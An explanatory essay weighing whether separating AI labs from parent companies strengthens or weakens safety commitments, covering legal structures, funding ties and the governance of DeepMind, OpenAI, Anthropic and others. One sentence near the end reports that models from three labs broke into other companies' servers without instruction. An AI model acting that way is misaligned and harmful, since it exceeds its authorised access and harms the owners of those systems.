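# Does separating an AI unit from its parent company strengthen or weaken its safety commitments?

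## What it means to separate an AI unit from its parent

Structural separation means placing an AI unit in a legal entity whose ownership, board or funding is partly or wholly independent of the parent company. Some of the most capable AI systems come from in-house labs, which a larger company owns and controls. The best-known is Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Others come from independent labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no controlling corporate parent, though large technology companies may invest in them and rent them computing power. Both kinds of lab have made safety commitments, which are stated promises to limit risk, for example by testing a system before release or refusing certain uses.

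People who want an AI lab to keep its safety commitments disagree about whether it should be separate from its parent company. Some want the lab to be beyond the control of a parent that has products to ship. Others want to keep it inside a rich company that has a reputation to lose, funds the lab, and is responsible for any harm it causes. Still others think that competition and the people in charge matter more than the legal form. Part of the disagreement is about what "separate" means, since a lab can be separate from its parent in one respect and tied to it in another.

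### The legal forms

A division is the least separate form an AI unit can take. It is not a legal entity, so the company signs its contracts, employs its staff and owes its debts. Its head answers to the company's executives, who can merge, shrink or close the division without asking anyone outside the company. A division's safety commitments therefore last only as long as those executives support them.

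A wholly owned subsidiary is a separate legal person, with its own directors, contracts and debts. Its directors give it little independence, however, because the parent holds every share and can appoint and dismiss them as it likes. In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, the directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary are also supposed to run it in the parent's interest. Legal separation matters more when the subsidiary causes harm it cannot pay for. Under the rule of limited liability, an owner, whether a private investor or a parent company, normally loses no more than it invested. A parent may therefore lose its subsidiary to a lawsuit and keep the rest of its assets.

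A subsidiary can also have its own directors but operate much like a division of its parent. In DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* for 2024, the directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited report that other Alphabet companies employ its entire workforce. Its business is to provide research and development services to the rest of the group, and its management reports to the Alphabet board on compliance matters.

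Some parents go further and sign an autonomy agreement, a contract or charter clause that leaves certain decisions to the subsidiary. It might promise a board with outside members, or a veto over military work. DeepMind sought terms of this general kind from Google and did not get them. Any such agreement is hard to enforce, because the parent owns the other party and can usually get it to accept an amendment. The agreement binds the parent only if somebody the parent cannot dismiss, such as a trustee or a charity, has a right to object.

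In an equity carve-out, the parent sells a minority stake in the subsidiary to outsiders and keeps control. Intel did this in 2022 with Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology. The parent still chooses the board, but the directors also owe duties to the outside shareholders. A listed subsidiary must also publish its accounts and describe its risks. The outside shareholders have good reason to complain if the parent strips the subsidiary of its assets, but no particular reason to do so if it drops an expensive safety promise.

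A spin-off turns the unit into a separate company and hands the shares to the parent's own shareholders, as eBay did with PayPal in 2015. On the first day the same people own both companies. The parent's management, however, has lost its authority over the unit, and with it any duty to keep paying for it. Journalists use the word more freely. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* applies it to Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Alphabet has never distributed to its shareholders.

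"Spin-out" is a still looser term that covers any move of a unit or its staff into a new company, with or without the parent's consent. In August 2026, for example, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several colleagues left to found Discovery Loop. Axios describes the company as independent, with Google as an investor and its cloud provider.

Another form of separation is the independent company with large minority investors. No corporate shareholder controls it, but a big investor can negotiate rights that ordinary shareholders don't usually get, such as a board seat, a veto, an exclusive supply contract or a licence to the technology. The size of a stake is therefore a poor guide to what the investor has obtained. When Microsoft took a 27% stake in the restructured OpenAI in October 2025, it also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 (Fortune, 2025).

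The last form, a company controlled by a nonprofit, does not fit neatly at the far end of the line because it still has a controller, though one legally bound to a charitable purpose. OpenAI is the leading example. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, explains from a critic's perspective how this control works. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company, but its power comes from a special share that lets it choose nearly the whole board, so it could sell the 26% and remain in control.

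Any of these arrangements can involve a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. A parent could own one outright, and an independent lab could do without the status. Anthropic, which has it, says the status gives its board legal latitude to consider wider effects when deciding, for instance, whether to deploy a system. The company did not think this was enough for the problems it expected, so it added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its shareholders that elects a majority of its board. Its doubt seems reasonable, because a board with this latitude can still give little weight to harm to outsiders, and under Delaware law only shareholders, not the outsiders harmed, can sue to enforce the balance.

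### Ownership, control and supply

"Independence" covers three separate questions: who owns the unit, who can overrule its decisions, and who supplies its money, computing power and customers. Ownership determines who gains if the unit prospers. Control is the ability to appoint the people who make decisions, or to reverse a particular decision, such as the release of a new model. Supply is easier to overlook, but few companies own enough computing power to train a leading AI model, and whoever can withhold it has influence over the unit even if they own no shares.

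At Anthropic, ownership is largely separate from voting control. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to figures from the final prospectus cited in *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but neither holding carries a vote on general matters. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its stock market listing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single share. Neither the trust nor that share has a claim on the profits.

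Amazon and Google look like passive investors in terms of ownership and control, but not in terms of supply. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud through April 2036, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud companies' marketplaces. Google obtained the right to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. A lab that must meet a revenue target to unlock its funding has a reason to release its models sooner, even though the target is not an instruction about safety. Zinner rightly cautions that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights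 does not show that any supplier has used them to press the company.

A separation may therefore change less than its announcement suggests. A spin-off transfers ownership and control in a day, but the new company may keep renting the old parent's data centres and selling through its shops. An autonomy agreement gives the unit some control but leaves ownership and supply unchanged.

### Safety commitments and how to judge them

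The commitments themselves fall into four kinds.

- Spending on safety research. The lab promises money, staff or a share of its computing power for work on making AI systems safe.
- Testing before release. The lab promises to examine a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before customers get it, sometimes with outsiders doing the examining.
- Limits on use. The lab rules out certain purposes or customers, such as autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.
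- Power to stop. The lab promises to halt development or release under stated conditions, or gives some person or body the authority to order a halt.

A lab's safety commitments come under pressure at different times. Safety research competes with product teams for money every quarter. A promise to test becomes hard to keep when a rival is about to release first, and a limit on use becomes hard to keep when a customer offers a contract that conflicts with it. Keeping a promise to stop development may lose a lab its place in the market, which is why labs hedge this promise the most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as treating testing and stopping differently. The company will host embedded evaluators, but it will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too.

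Separation could "strengthen" a commitment in any of four senses. The simplest is adoption, which means that the lab makes a promise it would not otherwise have made. Another is specificity, which means that an outsider could tell if the lab broke the promise. Almost any conduct satisfies a promise to test models "thoroughly", for example. If the lab instead promises to give a named outside evaluator four weeks with every major model, and to publish the findings before release, anyone can see a breach. Real charters can be vague on important points. OpenAI's articles of incorporation reserve all "safety and security decisions" to the Foundation but, as Bracy points out, do not define the phrase. It may include the power to stop, but a court or a journalist would struggle to say how far that power extends.

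Compliance under pressure is harder to observe. A lab shows very little by keeping a promise when it has no reason to break it; the informative cases are those in which a contract, a launch date or a shortage of cash gave it one. How hard a promise is to repeal depends on who must agree to withdraw it and whether the public would notice. The executives in charge of a division can edit a web page, but changing a charter provision may require the consent of shareholders, trustees or a state attorney general. It also matters how many of the people who must agree are independent of one another. Anthropic's trust, for example, can elect a majority of the board, but by Mowshowitz's reading the founders and employees acting together can overrule it.

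These measures can move in different directions. Separation might make a promise harder to repeal, because it is now written into a charter, but also harder to keep, because the new company is short of money and the parent no longer covers its losses. A clean record doesn't prove much by itself, since a lab that promises little will seldom break its word. A lab can also run every test it promised and still release a dangerous model because the tests were too weak to catch the danger.

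### The main labs in December 2026

Labs have recently moved in both directions along this range. Elon Musk's xAI was a separate company until February 2026, when it became a subsidiary of his rocket company, SpaceX (Fortune, 2026). Money was a major reason. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI's holding company as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of which came from Musk's other businesses. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so outside shareholders now own part of xAI's parent.

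Google DeepMind has stayed inside Alphabet. In August 2026 its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as a shift away from day-to-day management. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the unit as a senior vice-president and, Axios reported, answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Meta and Microsoft also keep their AI groups as divisions. Mark Zuckerberg, who holds super-voting shares, has the final say at Meta, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*.

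Anthropic, one of the independent labs, is now a listed company; it announced the close of its share offering on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Foundation was still in control in early December. The two companies use the label "Class N" differently, since OpenAI's Class N share controls the board while Anthropic's Class N shares have no general vote.

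| Lab | Place on the range | Who can overrule it | Money, computing power, customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | In-house; run much like a division, with a wholly owned British subsidiary | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Alphabet |
| Meta | In-house; division | Mark Zuckerberg, through super-voting shares | Meta |
| Microsoft AI | In-house; division | Microsoft's chief executive and board | Microsoft, which also has access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 |
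| xAI | In-house; subsidiary of SpaceX | SpaceX, under Elon Musk | SpaceX and Musk's other businesses |
| OpenAI | Independent; public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | OpenAI Foundation | Outside investors, among them Microsoft (27% in October 2025), and its own sales |
| Anthropic | Independent; listed public benefit corporation with large minority investors | Long-Term Benefit Trust (four of seven directors); founders' company (50.1% of the general vote) | Public shareholders; Amazon and Google as investors, cloud suppliers and sales channels |

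The rows overlap more than the table shows. Google owns one of these labs outright and 13.4% of another. Microsoft runs its own AI division, holds a large stake in OpenAI, and bought shares in Anthropic in November. In listing papers quoted by EconoTimes, Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as companies that "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

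## The case that separation protects safety

The argument for separation developed around Google, which bought DeepMind in 2014. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, who had sold the company and wanted some of the control back, made the argument from within Google. OpenAI's founders also made it, as outsiders. In a 2015 email, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that if someone was bound to develop AI, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first." Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff, quotes the email and gives the fullest statement of the case.

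Both groups had artificial general intelligence (AGI) in mind. OpenAI defines this as a highly autonomous system that does most economically valuable work better than people. Altman said in 2020 that a company that built AGI might capture all future value, which was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have." On this view, a parent company will want the lab's technology for its products, and its directors will side with shareholders when safety costs money. A separate lab can have disinterested directors, turn down business, and recruit people who care about its mission.

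### Reid Hoffman's pledge

*The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026), a biography that draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, describes how DeepMind's founders looked for the funding they needed for independence while they negotiated with Google. They recruited Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, to pledge $1 billion, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), which summarises the book.

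Hoffman's other spending in those years suggests his reasons. He helped fund OpenAI, which promised in its founding statement to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders" (OpenAI, 2015). In January 2017 he joined the Omidyar Network and the Knight Foundation in setting up a fund for research on the ethics and governance of AI. Fortune's *LinkedIn and eBay founders launch $27 million fund to tackle AI ethics* (2017) reported that the fund was meant to bring faith leaders and policymakers into the field. Hoffman seems to have wanted people other than a technology company's shareholders to have a say in how AI developed, and an independent DeepMind would have served that goal.

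Hoffman thought that good governance still needed capital. He told Fortune (2025) that philanthropy could not supply what OpenAI needed, and described its successive legal forms as "micro pivots" that raised money while keeping its governance centred on the mission. DeepMind would have faced the same problem. According to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, it lost £282 million in 2017, even after billing other Alphabet companies £54 million. At the exchange rates of the time, Hoffman's billion would have covered losses of that size for less than three years.

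### What a parent wants from its lab

A parent company that sells advertising, phones and cloud services can use almost anything its AI lab invents, and has a reason to want it soon. DeepMind's founders tried to guard against this before they sold the company to Google. Hodson, citing a person familiar with the deal, describes a contract that would put DeepMind's core AGI technology under an ethics board so that Google could not take control of it on its own. According to a *Book review* of Mallaby's biography, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to press Google for such a board.

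DeepMind's health unit shows why they worried. Suleyman wrote in 2016 that patient data would never be linked with Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018, five days after news of a new division called Google Health, DeepMind announced that its health unit would join it. It had told its partner hospitals three days earlier. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move without the hospital's consent, and that the change did not open patient data to other Google products. Still, Suleyman no longer controlled whether Google kept his promise.

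Health was a sideline, however, and Hodson also found that Google had interfered little with DeepMind in the five years after the purchase. Supporters of separation reply that this restraint depends on individuals. In 2019 Larry Page, the Google co-founder who then ran Alphabet, was sympathetic to DeepMind, and Hassabis, its chief executive, had researchers who might have left with him. Page gave up his post that December. Now that Hassabis and Jeff Dean have also given up their posts, Nolan (2026), in *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, describes a lab trying to prove that it can move fast enough without them. These changes make the reply more plausible, though they do not establish that any safety commitment has weakened.

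### Whom the directors answer to

"We don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders," Altman said in 2017, explaining why OpenAI was a nonprofit. The open letter makes this point in legal terms. A charity's directors, unlike an ordinary company's, owe a duty to the public that a state attorney general can enforce, and they may put safety first even if the company never makes a profit. Citing Delaware case law, the letter adds that a transaction that clearly threatens the charity's purpose does not bind it, even if disinterested directors approve.

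Shareholders also lose when a dangerous product ruins the company, so their interests and the public's often coincide. The argument for separation concerns the remaining cases, in which outsiders bear the harm or the harm exceeds everything the company is worth. A more difficult objection is that separate labs acquire shareholders too. OpenAI justified its 2024 plan to end nonprofit control by saying that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission." According to the letter, the board could already consider investors' interests whenever doing so served the mission, but it could not favour them at the mission's expense, which the structure was meant to prevent.

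Founders of later labs looked for something between a charity and an ordinary company. By 2023 Suleyman had left Google and started Inflection AI, a public benefit corporation, with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. He told Axios (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023) that he and his peers had chosen this form to experiment with incentives and governance. Anthropic added its trust because a public benefit corporation's directors are directly accountable only to stockholders. Its founders thereby accepted that a company without a parent could still end up serving its investors.

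The wording of a lab's purpose also matters. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in 2019 that its true mission was to make sure AGI went well, not to build it. On that reading, OpenAI's board could in principle fulfil the mission by letting somebody else build AGI first. Anthropic's purpose, according to the incorporation papers quoted in Willison (2026), is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. That wording gives less support to a director who wants to stop development altogether.

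Regulators have accepted part of this premise. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware settled the terms of OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, they required OpenAI to put its mission first in safety and security decisions. Not for Private Gain's *November update* welcomes this as recognition that the interests of shareholders and the public can conflict. It regrets that the requirement does not explicitly cover other decisions where the same conflict could arise, such as lobbying.

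### Directors with no stake in a release

A director who owns shares may gain from a launch. When OpenAI took on investors, it tried to keep that financial motive out of the decisions where it would do the most damage. Under the rules in OpenAI (2019), only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake at any one time, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Anthropic's trust applies the same idea to its trustees, who choose the directors. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised the company on the design, describe the trustees as experts in AI and ethics.

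But people without shares have interests too. Hoffman sat on OpenAI's board in 2019 while his charitable foundation was one of its investors, and he later co-founded Inflection, a competitor. Nothing suggests that he voted improperly, and a foundation's gains go to charity, but his position shows how hard it is to find somebody who understands the industry and has no connection with it. A director may also care about a reputation, a friendship with the chief executive or a favourite cause, and rules about shareholdings don't address these interests.

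The usual reply is that such interests at least vary, whereas every shareholder gains from a higher share price. That seems right, but outside directors still depend on managers for information. The open letter concedes that OpenAI's safeguards "were apparently not enough to prevent management from pushing to remove them." It asks for a board with its own staff and budget, relevant expertise and regular reports on possible conflicts with the mission. Independent directors also need power that lasts, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when it dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* similarly complains that Anthropic had never publicly demonstrated that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

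Hassabis still wants independent directors, but he now wants them on the board of an industry-wide standards body. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he called in July 2026 for such a body, with a majority-independent board. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, and might later have to pass the tests to release them in the United States. The body would examine both in-house and independent labs, so its protection would not depend on who owned them.

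### Refusing a customer, delaying a product

A division that turns down a customer can expect pressure from its parent company. A separate company has no parent, and OpenAI's founders promised to use this freedom in ways that few subsidiaries could. OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. In its 2019 announcement, OpenAI said it would merge with such an organisation even if its investors received nothing.

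However, a separate lab must find its own money. OpenAI began with pledges of $1 billion and expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. It raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit, according to the open letter, and by 2019 it wanted billions for computing power and staff. It still said it would concentrate on new technology rather than commercial products, and it hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Axios reported that by March 2026 OpenAI was testing advertisements and projecting a loss of $14 billion for the year.

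OpenAI's founders had foreseen this pressure and tried to reduce it by limiting what investors could gain. They capped the first investors' returns at 100 times the money put in, with any excess going to the nonprofit, and had every investor sign an agreement that the charter came first. The cap was so high that an investor who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion before it had any effect. It also didn't address the more important source of pressure, which is that a company losing money needs its next round of funding however little its investors are allowed to earn.

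Competition creates a further difficulty, because a company that is free to delay a launch is also free to rush one. The *Book review* relates Mallaby's account that AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing models until OpenAI, without orders from a parent company, rushed out ChatGPT in response to a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar.

Anthropic replies that a separate lab can change what its rivals compete over. When it published its safety policy in 2023, it hoped that other labs would adopt the same standard and start a "race to the top." In the announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it also assured customers that the policy would not change how they used its models or disrupt access to them, so the policy did not test Anthropic's willingness to lose business. In June 2026, days after filing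 to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development, provided that its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long called such warnings "doom marketing." The company's motive matters less here than its conditions, which are much the same as those Mowshowitz found in its listing papers.

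### Staff who chose the mission

OpenAI's founders hoped that its goal and structure would matter most to the best people in the field. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that twelve former employees, in a brief they prepared for Musk's lawsuit against the company, said OpenAI had used nonprofit control as a recruiting tool and that some of them had turned down Google or Anthropic because of it. Researchers who join for this reason are hard to replace. They can protest or resign if their leaders drift from the mission, and rivals will readily hire them.

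This kind of leverage does not obviously require a separate company. Hodson found it at DeepMind, where many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Google preferred to keep them than lose them to Facebook or Apple. A promised mission also does not guarantee that staff can enforce it. Todor Markov, one of the twelve, said the charter had been a "smoke screen" that attracted idealists while placing no real check on the company. He also told Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose heavily if the suit succeeded. He spoke out anyway, but others with similar holdings may not. OpenAI did not comment directly on the allegations about Altman, and said that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same.

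Defenders of separation can answer that the charter gave disappointed staff grounds to appeal to people outside the company. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied* records that the judge refused the former employees' brief because its factual assertions did not help with the legal questions then before the court. The attorneys general were more receptive. OpenAI's original plan would have left the nonprofit with no more power than a minority shareholder, but the nonprofit kept control under the final terms. It is hard to say how much the former staff contributed to that outcome. Employees of a parent company's division, though, would have had no charitable purpose to ask an attorney general to enforce.

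### Evidence that would count against the view

Some of the best evidence against the open letter's position is in the letter itself. It reports that OpenAI rushed safety tests to meet a launch date and broke a promise to give a fifth of its computing power to a safety team, both while the nonprofit was in control. The signatories can consistently reply that nonprofit control is necessary but not sufficient, and that OpenAI would have behaved worse without it. They also grant that a commercial company could, in principle, build AGI responsibly. But no single failure can disprove a defence of this kind, so the view can be tested only by comparing companies with and without nonprofit control.

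The view that separation protects safety would be much weaker if in-house labs kept similarly strict promises as often as independent labs when a contract or launch date was at stake. It would also be weaker if well-informed directors without shares approved the same releases as directors with shares, or if independent labs dropped expensive commitments whenever funding ran short while richer parent companies kept funding theirs. Google DeepMind is now a test of the claim that a parent company's restraint depends on individuals. That claim will look much weaker if DeepMind's new leaders hold back a model because of a safety finding while a rival is gaining customers, and Alphabet lets the decision stand.

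## The case that safety is better kept inside the parent

Hassabis spent years trying to free DeepMind from Google's control, but later decided that he had been asking for the wrong thing. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he says in Mallaby's biography. He argues that people who write a charter have to set firm limits years before they know what the technology will look like, and will probably set the wrong ones. In his view, a lab's leader helps by having a say when the decision is made, and gets that say by earning the trust of the company's other executives. Suleyman, who had pushed harder than anyone at DeepMind for an ethics board, has come to a similar view.

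Both men have an interest in this conclusion, since Hassabis works for Alphabet and Suleyman went on to run AI at Microsoft. Hassabis had also lost his argument with Google, and people often find reasons to be content with an outcome they argued against. Mallaby told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series* that Hassabis was unhappy that the biography gave a whole chapter to his attempts to leave. Still, few people know as much about what a lab can and can't get from its parent.

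Sundar Pichai's refusal to let DeepMind go fits how Google describes itself. In 2023, when Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other AI lab, Pichai and Hassabis called AI "the most significant way to deliver on our mission" in *Google DeepMind* and listed Search, YouTube and Gmail among the products AI had improved. A chief executive who believes that will not readily give away his best AI lab. But this is a business reason, and supporters of DeepMind's independence could also cite it. The safety case for keeping a lab inside its parent has to rest on other claims: that insiders have real influence, that a rich parent is patient and careful, and that a separate lab adds another competitor to the AI race.

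### Bright lines and a seat at the table

Google's pledge on weapons shows that a parent company can abandon a firm limit on its AI work. In 2018, after staff protested against a military contract called Project Maven, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It deleted the pledge in February 2025. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Hassabis may be right that people set such limits too early. But a company that has been offered a contract will find it hard to tell whether a limit is misplaced or just inconvenient, and inside a parent the same executives judge the limit and sign the contract.

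The Pentagon deal also tested how much a trusted insider can do. Hassabis and Jeff Dean had both signed a public pledge in 2018 that no machine should ever decide to kill a person (Field, 2026, *The messy politics behind Google's big AI shakeup*). In March 2026, Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had blacklisted for refusing to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Google signed its own Pentagon deal the next month. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, argued against the deal internally for months and tried to enlist Dean, then resigned in June. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

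Dean had worked at Google for 27 years and was probably as trusted as anyone there. Defenders of keeping safety in-house can reply that the public doesn't see private advice, and that the contract might have been worse without it. The contract does contain some restrictions, though Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called them "meaningless weasel words." Defenders can also point out that OpenAI signed a similar deal without a parent company pushing it. The episode therefore gives little support to separation itself, but it does count against the idea that respected insiders can enforce a limit their company wants to break.

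Influence inside the parent also protects safety only while the right person has it, and Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive in August 2026. He keeps some influence. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that he would go on advising DeepMind's leaders and would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters," which might give him more say over the largest questions. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has been at DeepMind for 13 years and has presumably earned some trust of his own. Peers argues in *What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* that the change means little because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. If so, Hassabis was further from ordinary release decisions than he assumes in his argument.

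A trustee's legal powers pass to the next trustee, but each new head of an in-house lab has to earn the company's trust again. Dean seems to have drawn the opposite lesson from Hassabis. Nolan reports that Dean told the New York Times that working outside a public company would let his new venture, Discovery Loop, make choices that were not purely in its financial interest.

### Money that can wait

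The financial argument is easier to support. DeepMind's first large backer was the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, whose partners wanted to know where the product was and eventually stopped investing. Google did not need a product soon. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that Google put nearly $1 billion a year into DeepMind's research, and he doubts that the lab could have raised enough to stay independent.

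DeepMind's work on proteins shows what this patience can make possible. After two years its system predicted the shapes of proteins better than any other, and the head of the team wanted to call the project a success and move on. Hassabis thought the predictions were still not accurate enough to help people design medicines, so he put someone else in charge and kept going. By 2020, four years after the project began, the team had succeeded, and the work later won a Nobel Prize. A lab that had to show investors revenue might well have stopped after two years.

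Much safety research produces nothing to sell, so it needs funding from elsewhere. An independent lab has to find that money while also paying for its next model. Mallaby cites leaked internal documents suggesting that OpenAI would need to raise $660 billion by 2030 before it broke even. He adds that much of the $120 billion round it had just announced was conditional or came as computing power instead of cash. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that having the best model is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do well without it. On this reasoning, Google would find it easier to hold back a model that fails a safety test.

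Google's record partly bears this out. Its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, missed three release deadlines in 2026, and the company kept making money from Search, YouTube and its cloud business. But the DeepMind engineers who spoke to Nolan blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding, so the delays are evidence that Google can survive a late release, but not evidence of whether it would choose to delay one for safety.

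The people who control the money also acted as if time was short. At a meeting with hundreds of employees in April, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin urged DeepMind to move faster, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). One engineer told Nolan of working 60-hour weeks for a long time because "it is a race." A profitable parent can be patient, but it decides each year how patient to be and with which projects. A safety team that recommends delaying a product offers its parent much less than protein research, which brought Google prestige and the hope of new medicines.

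### More to lose

A large company also has more to lose from an accident. Suppose a safety test costs $20 million and would cut the chance of an accident causing $10 billion of harm from 1% to 0.5%. The test prevents $50 million of expected harm, well above its cost. But a lab worth only $1 billion cannot lose more than that, so the test reduces the lab's expected losses by just $5 million, and on financial grounds the lab should skip it. A parent that would have to pay the full $10 billion has good reason to run the test.

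The example works only if a court can make the parent pay, which limited liability normally prevents when the lab is a subsidiary. The threat of lawsuits is therefore a reason to prefer a division, or a parent that guarantees its subsidiary's debts, but a much weaker reason to prefer in-house labs in general. The leading independent labs are also no longer small. OpenAI's Foundation alone held equity and share rights worth about $167 billion in early December 2026. OpenAI's investors have a great deal to lose, although much of that value would vanish after a serious accident and could not be used to compensate victims. No company could pay for the worst outcomes that AI researchers worry about, and when the harm exceeds what any company could pay, being bigger adds nothing to the incentive to prevent it.

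Reputation is the stronger part of this argument, because limited liability does not protect it. Customers who heard that a Google DeepMind model had helped somebody make a weapon would blame Google whichever legal entity had trained the model, and they might then trust Google's email and phones less. A new company with one product has no other businesses that such an incident could damage.

Those businesses can also give the parent a reason to rush. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google declared a "code red" because it feared for Search, its core business. A company with no search engine would have had less to protect. One engineer told Nolan that in 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Field quotes a former employee who described pressure to hire people able to launch products faster. Investors can punish a company for falling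 behind as well as for causing harm. Alphabet's shares fell by about 5% on the day of the August reshuffle, when its flagship model was months late, though the departure of several well-known researchers may explain the fall equally well.

A parent's reputation probably does most to prevent failures that would be embarrassing and easy to trace, such as a chatbot that insults its users. It protects less against a rare disaster that executives do not expect while they are in charge, particularly when delay would hurt the next quarter's results.

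### Reviewers already on the payroll

A company the size of Google already employs lawyers, security engineers and compliance staff, while a new company must hire them as it grows. Few start-ups could have matched the output of Google's Responsible Innovation team (RESIN), which sat in the compliance office and checked projects against the company's AI principles. Its roughly 30 people carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023, according to BTW Media's *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*.

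Early in 2024 the team lost its leader, and Google split it up. About nine in ten of its members went to the trust and safety division, which fights abuse of Google's services. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that nobody lost a job, and that a spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. That April Google moved other responsible-AI staff into DeepMind to put them "closer to where the models are built and scaled," according to its *Building for our AI future*.

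In 2026 Google did the reverse, moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into the division that handles lobbying and public policy, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul*. The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Some members feared losing their independence and their access to the people who build Gemini. Several asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them make its models safe.

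Google may be right about that, since RESIN belonged to the same division when it did its 500 reviews. A place in global affairs does not by itself stop a team from examining products. But testing a new model for dangerous abilities requires much closer contact with its developers, and when Google moved staff the other way in 2024, it gave such closeness as its reason. Google needed no outside consent for either move. A parent can provide more reviewers than a young lab could afford, but it can also reassign them all in a week.

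A large security staff doesn't guarantee containment either. Blueprint for Free Speech reports that in the summer of 2026 models built by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into other companies' servers without being told to. Meta runs its lab in-house and has long experience protecting large networks. Three companies are too few for a comparison, but nothing in these cases suggests that a parent's security department was enough.

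### Another competitor in the race

The last premise is that every separate lab is one more organisation that might release a dangerous model first. If each lab had a 90% chance of holding back a model it thought unsafe, and each decided independently, three labs would all hold back 73% of the time and six labs only 53%. Real labs watch one another, which could make the problem worse, because one release gives the others a reason to follow.

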